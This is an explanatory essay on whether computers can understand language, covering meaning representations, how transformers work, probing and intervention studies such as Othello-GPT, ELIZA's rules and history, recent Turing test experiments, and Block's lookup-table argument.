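# What It Would Take for a Computer to Understand Language

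## The question and the ideas needed to discuss it

In the everyday sense, understanding a sentence means grasping its meaning. Philosophers, linguists and computer scientists have argued for decades about whether a computer program can do that, and about what would count as evidence. Good replies, the most obvious evidence, are weaker evidence than they seem.

Suppose someone types into a chat program that the neighbour's dog bit the postman this morning. The program answers, "Oh no, that sounds awful. Is everyone all right?" The reply fits, but it would fit equally well if the postman had bitten the dog, or if the message had been about a car crash. A program could produce it just by finding "bit" on a list of words for unpleasant events. (ELIZA, a conversation program from 1966, used tricks of roughly this kind.) The exchange doesn't show that the program registers who bit whom. What more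 has to be true of a program before it is fair to say that it understood the sentence?

### Three things "understands" can mean

Part of the difficulty is the word itself. People who disagree about whether computers understand are often talking about different things.

Sometimes "understands" just means "replies fittingly". *Natural language processing*, the branch of computer science that deals with human language, has mostly used this meaning. According to *The Validity of Coreference-based Evaluations of Natural Language Understanding* (2026), the field has largely looked at whether a system can perform tasks that people believe require understanding. Such a test, which considers only what a system outputs for a given input, is called a *behavioural test*. Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, similarly recommends describing current systems by the concrete tasks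 they perform reliably, and not treating fluent style as a sign of beliefs or desires. That is sensible advice for anyone buying or regulating a product, but it leaves open what happens between the message and the reply.

A more demanding meaning is that the sentence produces a state inside the system that stands for what was said, here that the dog bit the postman. Casto, Fedorenko and colleagues (2025), in *What does it mean to understand language?*, distinguish between shallow and deep understanding in human readers. Shallow understanding recognises the words and how they fit together but ties them only to other words, while deep understanding builds up the situation they describe. Given a sentence about a man who transfers wet glue from one piece of wood to another, a deep reader may work out whether he scraped it off with a knife or pressed the two pieces together. They argue that the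 brain's language areas manage only shallow understanding, partly because these areas respond as strongly to "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" as to a sentence about walking a dog in the park. Their hypothesis that other brain regions produce deep understanding still needs testing, but the distinction doesn't depend on it.

Another relevant idea is the conscious experience of grasping something. In *A Phenomenal Theory of Grasping and Understanding*, the philosopher Bourget imagines Tara, a twelve-year-old who reads that the sun's volume is 1.3 million times the earth's. She believes it and can do sums with it, but she grasps it only when she sees a scale drawing. Bourget thinks that grasping a thought means having its content in *phenomenal consciousness*. A system has this kind of consciousness if there is "something it is like" to be that system, as *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?*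 (2025) puts it, borrowing from the philosopher Thomas Nagel. Others think that grasping a thought means being able to draw the right inferences. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Cognitive Phenomenology* entry also describes a dispute over whether conscious thought has any experience of its own beyond the inner speech and mental images that accompany it.

The rest of this report is about internal states that stand for what was said. It leaves out consciousness for two reasons. First, Tara's case suggests that the two can occur separately, since Tara has the fact in mind and reasons with it before the moment of grasping. Second, there is much less evidence about consciousness. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), which tabulates the evidence on several abilities of language models, rates the behavioural evidence on linguistic understanding as extensive and the evidence from internal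 representations as growing. For consciousness, the behavioural evidence is sparse and consists of self-reports, which researchers generally consider weak, and there is no agreement on what to measure inside the model.

Fitting replies are still evidence. If the chat program goes on to say correctly who needs a plaster and who might face a lawsuit, it begins to seem natural to explain this by a state that stands for the bite. But the replies don't prove that such a state exists. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the inner workings of neural networks, points out that two systems with identical inputs and outputs may run radically different computations, one robust and the other a brittle shortcut.

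A system's replies can also understate its abilities. *Language Models as Models of Language* (Millière, 2024) describes two tests of grammar. One team asked three versions of the language model GPT-3 directly whether various sentences were grammatical. The answers were often wrong, unstable and biased towards yes. Another team arranged the same sentences in pairs, one grammatical and one not, that differed in a single respect, and compared the probabilities that language models assigned to the crucial word. The models scored at or near the ceiling on most of the grammatical phenomena. A system can evidently be sensitive to a distinction that its answers to direct questions don't reveal.

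### Sentences and situations

An *internal state* is whatever a system stores, or has active, between input and output. If the chat program counts the words in "The neighbour's dog bit the postman this morning" and keeps the number 8 in memory, that 8 is an internal state.

A *representation* is an internal state that stands for something and can be correct or incorrect. For example, the fuel reading in a car's computer stands for the amount of petrol in the tank, and it is wrong if the float sticks. The stored 8 stands for the length of the message, not for the bite, and a miscount would make it wrong. Philosophers dispute exactly what makes a state a representation, and the Golden Gate Bridge feature will be the test case.

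To understand "The dog bit the postman", a computer needs a *meaning representation*, which stands for what a sentence says rather than the words it uses. A stored copy of the text doesn't qualify, but something like BIT(dog, postman) comes closer. The same formula would work for "It was the postman that the dog bit", which describes the same event in different words, while "The postman bit the dog" would need BIT(postman, dog).

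But a formula in capital letters is still a string of letters. It has to connect somehow with how things are, and this is the job of situations. A *situation* is a set of things together with the facts about them. Take two very small ones, each containing only the dog and the postman, and write down who bit whom as a list of pairs with the biter first:

- Situation A: bites = {(dog, postman)}
- Situation B: bites = {(postman, dog)}

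We can now add the rule that BIT(x, y) is true in a situation exactly when the pair (x, y) is on that situation's list. BIT(dog, postman) is then true in A and false in B. The rule gives the sentence its *truth condition*, which is what a situation must be like for the sentence to be true in it. Someone who hears that the dog bit the postman knows what would make the sentence true, even if they have no idea whether it is. Knowing this truth condition seems to be a large part of understanding the sentence.

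A representation is *evaluable* if it has a value that depends on the situation. The value of a statement is true or false. The value of a question is its answer, so "Whom did the dog bite?" has the value "the postman" in A and "nobody" in B. A command such as "Put the dog on a lead" has the value "obeyed" if the dog ends up on a lead and "not obeyed" otherwise. Much of the later argument depends on this property, because a program can translate sentences into an elaborate code without ever using the code in a way that depends on the situation.

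A computer can evaluate a formula against situation A, but the computer stores situation A as just a list of symbols too. *Grounding* is the term for whatever connects the "dog" on that list to an actual dog.

### How a language model works

A *language model* is a neural network trained to predict the next piece of text, such as what comes after "The dog bit the". A neural network is in effect a huge formula with adjustable numbers called *weights*. Nearly all current language models use a design called the *transformer*.

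A preparatory step splits the text into *tokens*, which are words or parts of words. Short common words are usually one token each, but longer words may be split in odd places. Millière notes that GPT-3 receives "linguistics" as "ling", "u" and "istics".

Each token then becomes a list of numbers. At the start, the list depends only on the token and its position, so "bank" in a given position starts with the same list whether the text is about rivers or money.

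Next come the layers, 96 of them in GPT-3, and each one rewrites the lists. A layer has two parts. The first, *attention*, moves information between positions: for each token it computes how relevant the earlier tokens are, and mixes in material from their lists in proportion. If "mud" and "fish" came earlier, the list for "bank" now shifts towards the riverbank. The second part, called a *multi-layer perceptron* (MLP), works on each list separately, combining what has arrived and adding associated information from the weights. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, give the example of combining "Golden Gate" with "Bridge" and then adding that the thing is in San Francisco. Both parts add to the list without wiping it. If h is the list going into a layer, then, leaving out a rescaling step,

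h′ = h + Attention(h)

h_new = h′ + MLP(h′)

After the last layer, the model converts the final token's list into a score for every token in its vocabulary, and the scores into probabilities. "Man" will presumably get a higher probability than "ceiling". The program then uses a selection rule to pick one token, appends it to the text, and repeats the process.

The weights come from training. At first the predictions are no better than chance. After each prediction, the training procedure compares it with the token that came next and adjusts the weights slightly so that the error would be smaller next time. Developers usually follow this with more training on sample instructions and on human judgements of the answers. Lin stresses that this further training changes the same weights rather than adding a separate filter. The weights don't change while the system is in use.

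Knowledge could be stored in two places in a language model, its weights and its *activations*. Training sets the weights, which then stay the same for every message. The activations are the lists of numbers that the model computes as it processes a message, so they change with every message. If anything in the model represents who bit whom this morning, it has to be in the activations. Researchers use the term *feature* for a pattern in the activations that occurs when a particular thing or property comes up.

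This description does not seem to answer the question. Sceptics sometimes argue that because the network predicts words, word statistics must be all it has. Beckmann and Queloz reply, rightly it seems, that the training task reveals little about how a network performs it. The task is therefore also little evidence that a network has more than word statistics. A record of who did what might help a network predict the next word after a long story, but we have to examine a given network to find out whether it keeps one.

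### Probes and interventions

The activations are fully open to inspection, which is more than anyone can say for a brain, but nobody can read them by eye. A *probe* is a small classifier that does the reading. To build one for the bite, a researcher would run many sentences through the model, some in which the dog does the biting and some in which the postman does, and save the list of numbers x from a chosen layer each time. The simplest probe, a linear one, then learns a list of weights w and a constant b so that the score

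w · x + b

comes out positive when the dog is the biter and negative when the postman is. (The dot means: multiply the two lists number by number and add up the results.) If the probe also gets new sentences right, then information about who bit whom is present in the activations.

A successful probe shows only that the information is present. The probe may have learned the task itself, since a powerful enough classifier can learn to pull almost any labels out of a rich set of numbers. Careful researchers therefore also train it on random labels and subtract that accuracy from its accuracy on the real ones. A score of 95% on real labels is weak evidence if the probe also scores 90% on random ones.

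The other problem is that the model may never use the information. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) found this in networks that count the objects in an image. In the final layer, probes could read the count accurately from the parts of the network's activity that corresponded to the objects, yet swapping those parts for others did not affect the answer. In the middle layers, swaps changed the answer even though probes recovered little about the count. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) adds the more philosophical worry that even a neat mapping from internal states to the world does not necessarily mean the system represents the world, because different networks can have similar internal geometry without being sensitive to the same property of the input.

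Researchers therefore use *interventions*, which change an internal state and check whether the output changes as predicted. One kind removes information by subtracting the component of the activations that lies along the probe's direction w. Another copies information from one run of the model to another. For example, researchers can run the model on "The postman bit the dog", copy the part of the activations that the probe reads, and paste it into a run on "The dog bit the postman". If the model now answers that the dog needs the plaster, it was using that state.

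The best-known demonstration of the two methods together, which Beckmann and Queloz retell at length, uses the board game Othello. Li and colleagues trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, only on lists of moves. Othello players constantly flip each other's discs, so a list of moves doesn't directly show who holds which square. The model still produced legal moves, even in the quarter of possible games that the team had kept out of training. Li uses an analogy to explain what the team did next. A crow hears two people calling out their Othello moves day after day and starts calling out legal moves of its own. By its perch, the people find two sorts of seeds laid out like the current board, which corresponds to what a successful probe finds. They then rearrange some of the seeds, and the crow's next call is legal only on the rearranged board. This step corresponds to the intervention,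 and its result is much harder to explain away than the probe's.

In the real experiment, linear probes failed at first, but more complex ones had error rates as low as 1.7%. Nanda and colleagues later showed that linear probes work almost perfectly if they classify pieces as "mine" or "yours" instead of "black" or "white". Both teams also altered the model's internal board, and the model then made moves that were legal only on the altered board.

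Othello-GPT shows that training on next tokens alone can produce an internal record of a situation, and that the model can use this record to make its predictions. It doesn't show that ordinary language models keep such records for English sentences. An Othello board has only 64 squares and no hidden information, and even there the model seemed to rely less on its record of the board towards the end of a game. Interventions can also give misleading results. Barez and colleagues warn that if removing a piece of information changes nothing, the model may have a second copy elsewhere, and that if a change has the expected effect, it may have worked through an unintended route.

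### Five questions for every case

The cases run from ELIZA to the language models of 2026, and several are thought experiments that nobody could build. The same five questions apply to all of them.

1. Does the system reply fittingly?
2. Does it work by a general method, one that carries over to sentences nobody prepared it for?
3. Does it form an evaluable representation of what the sentence says, whose value depends on the situation?
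4. Does it use that representation, so that a change to the representation would change the reply accordingly?
5. What, if anything, connects the representation to the dogs and postmen of the actual world?

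## ELIZA: fitting replies without interpretation

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), wrote ELIZA in the early 1960s. Users typed a message at a teletype, a kind of electric typewriter connected to the computer, and the program typed a reply. The program itself contained almost nothing about English. It took its words and rules from a separate file called a *script*. The famous script, DOCTOR, made it reply like a psychotherapist who mostly turns the patient's remarks into questions. *ELIZA* (1966) includes the whole DOCTOR script, so anyone can work out by hand what the program does with a given sentence.

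### How the program finds a reply

A script is mainly a list of keywords with rules attached. The program goes through four steps.

1. *Scan and swap.* It looks up each word of the message in the keyword list, from left to right, and makes some fixed substitutions on the way. "I" and "me" become YOU, "my" becomes YOUR, "am" becomes ARE, and "you" becomes I.
2. *Choose a keyword.* Every keyword has a rank, which is zero unless the script gives another number. The highest rank wins, and in a tie the first keyword wins. "My" has rank 2 and "computer" has rank 50, so "I am sad about my computer" gets the reply DO COMPUTERS WORRY YOU.
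3. *Cut up the sentence.* Each keyword has a list of *decomposition patterns*, which the program tries in order until one fits. In a pattern, 0 stands for any number of words, including none. The pattern `0 YOU ARE 0` therefore fits anything that contains YOU ARE, and it cuts the text into four parts: whatever comes before, YOU, ARE, and whatever comes after.
4. *Build the reply.* Each pattern has several *reassembly rules*, which are replies with a numbered gap. In `HOW LONG HAVE YOU BEEN 4`, the fourth part of the sentence goes where the 4 is. The program works through these rules in turn, so it doesn't repeat one until it has used them all.

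Punctuation simplifies the job further by limiting the program to one phrase per message. If the program has already found a keyword when it reaches a comma or full stop, it throws away the rest of the message. If it hasn't, it throws away everything up to that point.

In the input "I am afraid of big dogs", the keywords are "I" and "am". Both have rank zero, so ELIZA uses "I", which comes first. After the swaps, the text reads YOU ARE AFRAID OF BIG DOGS. The first pattern for "I" requires YOU followed by WANT or NEED, so it fails. The next two require a word such as SAD or HAPPY somewhere after YOU ARE, so they also fail, as do a few more. Then `0 YOU ARE 0` matches, with AFRAID OF BIG DOGS as the fourth part. Its first reassembly rule produces IS IT BECAUSE YOU ARE AFRAID OF BIG DOGS THAT YOU CAME TO ME, which is a good question for a therapist to ask.

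If the user then types "I am seven percent Thursday", the same pattern fits, and the program moves on to the second rule and replies HOW LONG HAVE YOU BEEN SEVEN PERCENT THURSDAY. Invented words work just as well, so "I am glimp of the frobbed" gets DO YOU BELIEVE IT NORMAL TO BE GLIMP OF THE FROBBED. Weizenbaum compares the method to a foreigner who understands only the words "I am", wants to seem sympathetic, and asks how long the speaker has been whatever came next.

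ELIZA's reply to a sentence that makes sense is stronger evidence that it doesn't understand. "I am not sad" fits the earlier pattern for sad people, because that pattern allows any words between ARE and SAD. The first reply listed for the pattern keeps SAD and drops NOT, so the program prints I AM SORRY TO HEAR YOU ARE SAD. It would print the same reply to "I am sad". The two sentences contradict each other, but the program doesn't distinguish between them.

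If a message contains no keyword, the program usually replies with one of four stock remarks, such as PLEASE GO ON. "The neighbour's dog bit the postman" and "The postman bit the neighbour's dog" are both messages of this kind.

ELIZA has one cleverer fallback for input that contains no keyword. Whenever "my" is the winning keyword, the program also builds a second reply from the same sentence and saves it for later. In Weizenbaum's sample conversation, the user mentions that "my boyfriend made me come here". Many turns later the user types just "Bullies", and the program asks whether that has anything to do with the fact that the boyfriend made the user come there. The program gave this reply because "Bullies" contained no keyword, a counter happened to be in the right position, and the boyfriend sentence was next in the queue. Any other input without a keyword would have produced the same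 reply at that point, even though the reply seems to connect the bullying with the boyfriend.

### What the program keeps between turns

Between messages, ELIZA keeps the queue of saved replies, the number of the reply it last used for each pattern, and the counter that determines when to use the queue. It deletes each saved reply after using it. It has no record of who the user is, what has happened to them, or what they have agreed or denied. In *Contextual Understanding by Computers* (1967), Weizenbaum pointed out that every reply in the sample conversation except the one to "Bullies" depended only on the message just before it, so readers supplied any other continuity themselves.

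None of these stored items is a meaning representation. The number attached to a pattern gives a position in a list of replies. The boyfriend sentence comes closer, but it is only the user's text with the pronouns swapped. No procedure in the program depends on whether the sentence is true.

ELIZA therefore does quite well on the first of the five questions, since its replies often fit. It also has a general method of a sort, because `0 YOU ARE 0` works on sentences that Weizenbaum never thought of. But it forms no evaluable representation, so it has nothing to use or to connect to actual dogs and postmen. The *ELIZA problem* is that a program can give fitting replies with no internal state that stands for what the user said.

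This analysis rests on Weizenbaum's original code as well as a published description. In *ELIZA Reanimated*, Lane, Hay and colleagues (2025) describe getting the code running again in December 2024, after a colleague and an MIT archivist had found a printout among Weizenbaum's papers. With the published script, the program reproduced the sample conversation except in two places, where this early version lacked a feature. They also found that the message "you are 999 today" crashes the program because it treats the number as a memory address.

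### What Weizenbaum thought it showed

Weizenbaum published the details partly so that readers would stop calling his program intelligent. He expected them to see the rules and say "I could have written that." According to Shrager's *ELIZA Reinterpreted* (2024), he had set out to build a platform for research on conversation between people and machines, not a chatbot. The 1966 paper does suggest experiments, such as making the replies steadily worse to find out when people stop believing in them.

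Weizenbaum chose psychotherapy because a therapist can pretend to know almost nothing about the world. If a patient mentions a boat ride and the therapist says "Tell me about boats", the patient assumes the therapist has a reason for asking, not that the therapist has never heard of boats. The patient then supplies the background knowledge and the insight, and gives the therapist credit for both. ELIZA showed, in Weizenbaum's words, "how easy it is to create and maintain the illusion of understanding".

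In the 1967 paper, Weizenbaum is more generous to machines. He argues that to be certain someone has understood you, you would need to see everything they believe, which would amount to having lived their life. Since nobody can do this, no test of understanding is completely reliable. It would also be unfair to require a sentence to call up the same images in a machine as in the speaker, because people don't meet that standard with each other. They understand each other acceptably, and what is acceptable depends on the purpose of the conversation. He concludes that a machine's understanding should likewise be relative to some objective.

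This seems right as an account of how much understanding a conversation needs. A ticket clerk doesn't have to know why you are going to Leeds. But achieving the conversation's purpose can't be enough to count as understanding. DOCTOR's purpose was to keep people talking, and Weizenbaum admits that it did so by hiding its misunderstandings. A program can do that without representing anything that was said. Yet he suggests towards the end of the paper that relevant questions and correct answers justify saying that his programs understood what they were told, which is too generous in DOCTOR's case.

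The case for interpretation is stronger for the second program in the paper, also called ELIZA, which Weizenbaum designed to reveal misunderstandings. He added a component that could store facts and calculate with them. When a user typed that the radius of a ball was 10 and asked for its area, the program first asked whether it should treat the ball as a circle. The user said no. It then proposed a sphere, the user said yes, and it answered 1256.6359. This reply depends on a stored fact about the ball, since the same rules would give about 314 for a radius of 5, though the program can do this only for a small part of geometry.

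### The salesman and the ELIZA effect

In the best-known story about ELIZA, a salesman called up Weizenbaum's program by mistake and thought he was connected to an MIT professor. The cognitive scientist Longuet-Higgins recounts the exchange in *To Mind via Semantics*. The salesman asked whether he could use the computer that morning, and the program replied, "Why do you ask?" He explained that he might be able to make some extra sales, and the program asked why he wasn't sure. When he wrote that his customers had never seen a demonstration, it asked whether this meant very much to him. He said of course it did, and the program replied that he seemed very positive about that. When he protested that this was ridiculous, the program asked what he meant by it. Finally he asked if there was any reason why he couldn't use the computer now, and the program asked to hear more about his prospective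 customers. He typed a phone number and told the supposed professor to dial it.

Daniel Bobrow, whom the caller thought he was typing to, remembered the circumstances differently. In *A Turing Test Passed*, he places the episode at Bolt Beranek and Newman (BBN), the technology company in Cambridge, Massachusetts, where he worked. The "salesman" was a BBN vice president in charge of selling Telcomp, the company's computing service. He came into BBN's computer room at about nine on a Saturday morning and found a note on the teletype telling people to type their messages there and end them with a full stop. Bobrow often worked from a teletype at home, and the vice president assumed the two machines were linked.

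The program was a version of DOCTOR in the programming language Lisp, not Weizenbaum's own. It was probably the near-copy that, according to Lane and colleagues, Bernie Cosell wrote at BBN soon after the 1966 paper appeared. The Computer History Museum dates what is apparently another printing of the story, Bobrow's *How ELIZA Passed the Turing Test*, to 1967. Bobrow's account of the caller, the place and the program is more trustworthy than Longuet-Higgins's, since Bobrow was involved and Longuet-Higgins was not.

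It also has a better ending, in which the vice president forgot the full stop after his last message, so the program printed nothing. Furious, he phoned Bobrow, woke him up and asked why Bobrow was being so snotty. Bobrow asked what he meant by that, which is roughly what DOCTOR would have replied. Longuet-Higgins's version also leaves out that the vice president had typed "perspective customers", and that the program repeated the error when it asked to hear more about them.

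This story is weak evidence for the *ELIZA effect*, the tendency to credit a simple program with humanlike qualities such as understanding, though people often cite stories like it as evidence. The vice president wasn't trying to find out what he was talking to, he had a sensible reason for thinking it was Bobrow, and the replies didn't strike him as understanding. In *How My Program Passed the Turing Test*, Humphrys describes a similar case from 1989, when he put an ELIZA-like program on the internet, where people weren't expecting one. He attributes its success to surprise and to its relentless rudeness.

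Weizenbaum's own anecdote is more relevant, because it involves someone who knew ELIZA was a program. His secretary, who had watched him work on it for a long time, asked to try it and after a few sentences asked him to leave the room. Weizenbaum took this as a sign of how well the illusion worked. He may have been right, but she may simply not have wanted her boss to read over her shoulder, just as people want privacy when they write in a diary. These stories show that people can mistake a program for a person when they have no reason to suspect it is a program. They are much weaker evidence that people who know it is a program still believe it understands them.

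### Turing's test, with ELIZA as the baseline

Better evidence about the first kind of mistake comes from experiments based on a 1950 proposal by the mathematician Alan Turing. In his *imitation game*, an interrogator exchanges written messages with two hidden players, a woman and a man who pretends to be a woman, and tries to tell which is which. Turing suggested replacing the man with a machine and asking whether the interrogator would be wrong as often. In the usual modern version, known as the *Turing test*, the players are a human and a machine.

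Shieber (1994), in *Lessons from a Restricted Turing Test*, traces the often-quoted pass mark for the Turing test to Turing's expectation that by the year 2000 the average interrogator would identify the machine correctly no more than 70% of the time after five minutes. Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues (2026) note in *Who are you?* that this was a forecast, not the criterion for passing.

In *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?*, Jones and Bergen (2023) ran a simplified version of the test online. Each interrogator talked to one "witness" for up to five minutes and then decided whether it was a human or a machine. They analysed 4,730 games. They included ELIZA as a baseline that any alert interrogator ought to identify as a machine.

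Their later study, released in 2025 as *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* and published in final form as *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (2026), returned to a design closer to Turing's. Each interrogator talked to a human and a machine at once, on a split screen, and had to choose the human. A machine that nobody could tell from a person would win 50% of the time. The participants, 126 undergraduates and 158 people from a website for paid research volunteers, played 1,023 games. In a further run, 205 paid volunteers played fifteen-minute games, with GPT-5 replacing GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had withdrawn by then.

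The table shows how often interrogators took each system for the human, in percent.

| System | One witness, 5 min | Two witnesses, 5 min | Two witnesses, 15 min |
|---|---|---|---|
| ELIZA | 22 | 23 | 17 |
| GPT-3.5, best prompt | 20 | – | – |
| GPT-4, best prompt | 50 | – | – |
| GPT-4o, no persona | – | 21 | – |
| LLaMa-3.1, no persona | – | 38 | – |
| LLaMa-3.1, persona | – | 56 | 56 |
| GPT-4.5, no persona | – | 36 | – |
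| GPT-4.5, persona | – | 73 | – |
| GPT-5, persona | – | – | 59 |

Human witnesses scored 66% in the first experiment. ELIZA famously beat GPT-3.5 in that experiment, but only by two percentage points, with 171 games for ELIZA and 79 for the best GPT-3.5 prompt, so the difference could easily be chance. In the more interesting later result, neither GPT-4o nor GPT-4.5 did significantly better than ELIZA in either group of participants when they had no persona.

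Roughly a fifth of interrogators chose ELIZA, a 1960s program, over a real person, which gives some support to the ELIZA effect. But many of them chose it because it didn't behave like the AI systems they knew. One interrogator thought an AI wouldn't be so rude, a judgment that doesn't require believing ELIZA understood anything.

A *persona prompt* is text placed before the conversation that tells a language model what character to play. Even without one, the models in the three-party test had instructions to convince the interrogator that they were human. The persona prompt added that they should respond as a young, introverted person who knows internet culture and uses slang. It raised GPT-4.5's score from 36% to 73% without changing the model's weights. If the score measured how well the model understood the interrogator's sentences, adding a persona should not have changed it nearly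 as much.

The 2023 experiment supports the same conclusion. GPT-4's score ranged from 6% to 50%, depending mostly on the prompt, and instructions to make more spelling mistakes generally raised it. The best prompt told the model to be bad at maths and not very knowledgeable. In the three-party test, 61% of games involved small talk and only 12% involved questions about knowledge or reasoning. Ignorance was one of the more reliable signs that a witness was human, so a machine may do better by hiding some of what it can do. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen says the test increasingly measures humanlikeness.

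Newer variants also suggest that the score depends heavily on what the game requires a system to imitate. *Human or Machine?* (2026) tested systems that talk aloud. In English, listeners judged human speakers to be human 87% of the time, but the best system 38% of the time. Wellyanto and colleagues had a language model imitate one of the researchers in chats with that person's friends and colleagues. The friends and colleagues picked the real person in 13 of 20 rounds, too few to rule out guessing.

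The comparison between ELIZA and GPT-4o is the clearest reason not to read these scores as measures of understanding. Their scores are practically equal, but GPT-4o can tell you who needs a plaster after the dog bites the postman, while ELIZA's DOCTOR script has no keywords for any part of that question.

Still, Turing has a good reply. We have no direct access to other people's understanding either, and we judge it largely by what they say. If no amount of questioning reveals a difference between a person and a machine, he argued, we have no grounds for calling only the person intelligent. He meant the questioning to be demanding, with chess, mathematics and poetry among the topics. ELIZA is no counterexample to a test like that, because its replies fit only when people talked to it as patients. Weizenbaum observed that the replies quickly deteriorated when people stopped doing so. Jones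 and Bergen add that in the three-party version a machine has to seem more human than half of the real people it competes with, which they doubt it could do by surface tricks alone. That seems fair, and it makes a high score harder to dismiss than ELIZA's success in fooling one vice president.

ELIZA discredits casual conversation as a test of understanding, but not necessarily long and searching questioning. The philosopher Ned Block argued that even answering such questions flawlessly would not prove understanding, because a machine could in principle have all its replies stored in advance.

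## A machine that looks up every reply

Nobody will ever build Block's imaginary machine. Unlike ELIZA, it has a sensible reply to anything someone could type to it in an hour. Block argued in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) that it would still have no intelligence. By "intelligence" he means having thought or reason, rather than being clever, so the argument also applies to understanding.

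### The argument step by step

Block argues against *behaviourism* about intelligence, the view that being intelligent consists in behaving, or being able to behave, in certain ways. He first makes this view as strong as he can by defining intelligence as the capacity to reply sensibly to any series of remarks, including those that nobody happens to make. He prefers this to defining intelligence as fooling a judge, because a machine might pass a single test by luck and judges can be gullible.

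1. People can type only finitely many different conversations in an hour.
2. In principle, a team of programmers could list every one of these in which the second speaker's contributions are sensible. To keep the replies consistent, they might answer as Block's Aunt Bertha would.
3. A very simple machine could converse by searching the list. When the interrogator types A, the machine finds the conversations that begin with A, picks one at random and types its second sentence, B. When the interrogator types C, it finds the conversations that begin with A, B and C, and types the fourth sentence of one of them. It always finds something, so it has the capacity to reply sensibly to anything.
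4. But the machine isn't intelligent. Block says it "has the intelligence of a toaster", and that whatever intelligence its replies show is the programmers'.

So the capacity to reply sensibly isn't enough for intelligence, and it matters how a system produces its replies.

The first three steps are hard to dispute if "in principle" is read broadly. To support the fourth, Block describes a man called Jones, who plays brilliant chess against two grandmasters at once. Jones copies each grandmaster's moves onto the other board, so in effect the two are playing each other, and the games are no evidence of how well Jones plays. Similarly, if the machine makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of that pun for that point in the conversation.

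Block thinks a program's intelligence need not be that of its programmers. They might build in general methods for learning and solving problems, and the program would then give replies that none of them had thought of. He compares them to parents, whose efforts may produce an intelligent child without making the child's intelligence theirs.

In a footnote, he adds that the machine would be just as unintelligent if it had come about by cosmic accident, without programmers. It is unintelligent because it does so little, and the programmers' work only explains why it seems to do more.

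If you tell Block's machine that the dog bit the postman, it will reply correctly to both "Who needs a plaster?" and "Who might sue?", but the two replies come from separate entries. If an engineer changed the first reply to "the dog", the second would stay the same. In a program that stored BIT(dog, postman) and worked out both replies from it, one change to the formula would alter both. From turn to turn, Block's machine keeps only the text of the conversation so far, which doesn't count as a meaning representation.

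### The size of the table

Suppose that the interrogator can choose from only a thousand remarks at each turn, and that the machine needs just one reply to each. The first turn requires 1,000 entries and the second 1,000 × 1,000, or a million. By the thirtieth turn, the table needs

1,000³⁰ = (10³)³⁰ = 10⁹⁰ entries.

There are roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe, so each atom would have to store ten billion entries.

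Real conversation is much less restricted. Block mentions an estimate of 10¹⁵ meaningful twenty-word sentences, chosen more or less arbitrarily, which gives 10¹⁵⁰⁰ conversations of a hundred sentences. McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, allows longer messages and counts about 10³⁶⁷ possibilities for a single turn. Over fifty turns that makes about 10¹⁸³⁵⁰. (McDermott gives 10¹⁷⁵⁰⁰, but at this size it hardly matters.)

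Block replies that his machine only has to be logically possible. If someone defined life in a way that made paper clips alive, we could reject the definition without having a better one. Likewise, he thinks one conceivable machine that replies sensibly without intelligence is enough to refute a definition of intelligence as the capacity to reply sensibly.

### A conclusion about evidence and one about the concept

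People draw two different conclusions from lookup tables. The first is about evidence. In *What Enables a Machine to Understand?* (1985), Sloman imagined a huge table written by a programmer who had anticipated all our questions. It would pass our tests but might surprise us unpleasantly later, because it has gaps that our tests happened to miss. No finite set of tests can show that a system has the powers it would need to pass a wider range of them.

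Block's conclusion is about the concept of intelligence. His table has a reply for every remark that could come up in an hour's conversation. On his view, even someone who knew all of the machine's replies, and so had nothing left to learn from testing it, would still have to find out how it produced them to judge whether it was intelligent.

Shieber (2006), in *Does the Turing Test Demonstrate Intelligence or Not?*, accepts Block's conclusion in principle but argues that real tests can rule out a lookup table. Each additional bit of information in a conversation doubles the number of conversations the table has to cover, so even an enormous table can handle only short ones. Shieber starts from an upper estimate of 10¹²⁰ bits for the storage capacity of the universe and raises it to 10²⁰⁰ to be safe. That is about 2⁶⁷⁰, so a table of that size could cover roughly 670 bits of conversation.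 At about one bit per character, this is 140 words, or less than a minute of speech.

Shieber's later calculations put the machine's limit even lower. In *There Can Be No Turing-Test–Passing Memorizing Machines* (2014), he accounts for the time signals need to cross the store and finds that the machine would last about 27 seconds. With a radius of one mile and a more realistic storage density, it would last 5.6 seconds.

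This settles the matter for pure lookup, but less so for other methods. Shieber's statistical argument relies on the assumption that testers draw their questions at random from all possible ones, which human interrogators don't do. A system could also store much less and fill the gaps with tricks, like the hybrid Block suggests, which combines a modest table with some of ELIZA's rules. To conclude that a machine is intelligent because it isn't a lookup table, Shieber also needs the premise that anything that replies sensibly without a gigantic store is intelligent. As Block points out, a limit on storage is already a condition on what goes on inside the machine.

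McDermott objects to the conclusion about the concept. Suppose a program could model Aunt Bertha's mind and would have her beliefs and intentions. (McDermott leaves consciousness aside.) A compiler, which prepares programs to run on a computer, often makes them faster by *unrolling* loops. If an instruction has to run three times, for example, the compiler may write it out three times. The Bertha program is one big loop that reads a remark, updates what it has stored and replies. Since the conversation ends after an hour, a compiler could in principle unroll the loop completely and keep simplifying until all that remained was a gigantic tree of the form "if the interrogator types this, print that". This tree is Block's table, and it gives exactly the same replies as the program. McDermott asks at what point in the process the intelligence disappeared.

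It's a good question, but arguments that rely on our being unable to find the point where something changes are generally weak. Nobody can say which lost hair makes a man bald, but some men are bald. The argument also has a more specific problem. Replacing "work out what Bertha would reply" with a finished reply requires working out that reply, and this has to be done for every entry in the table. If running the Bertha program involves thinking, filling in the table seems to involve it too, and that thinking is over before the conversation starts. McDermott rejects tables filled in by human actors, because anyone who talks to such a table is really talking to the actors with a delay. The same objection seems to apply to a table filled in by the Bertha program. He calls the transformations mindless, which is plausible for the unrolling but not for filling in the replies.

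Another of McDermott's points is stronger. One can describe any computer that runs for an hour as a tree of inputs and outputs, even if it reasons its way to every reply. The description doesn't specify how the computer gets from one state to the next, so it can't show that the computer does nothing interesting.

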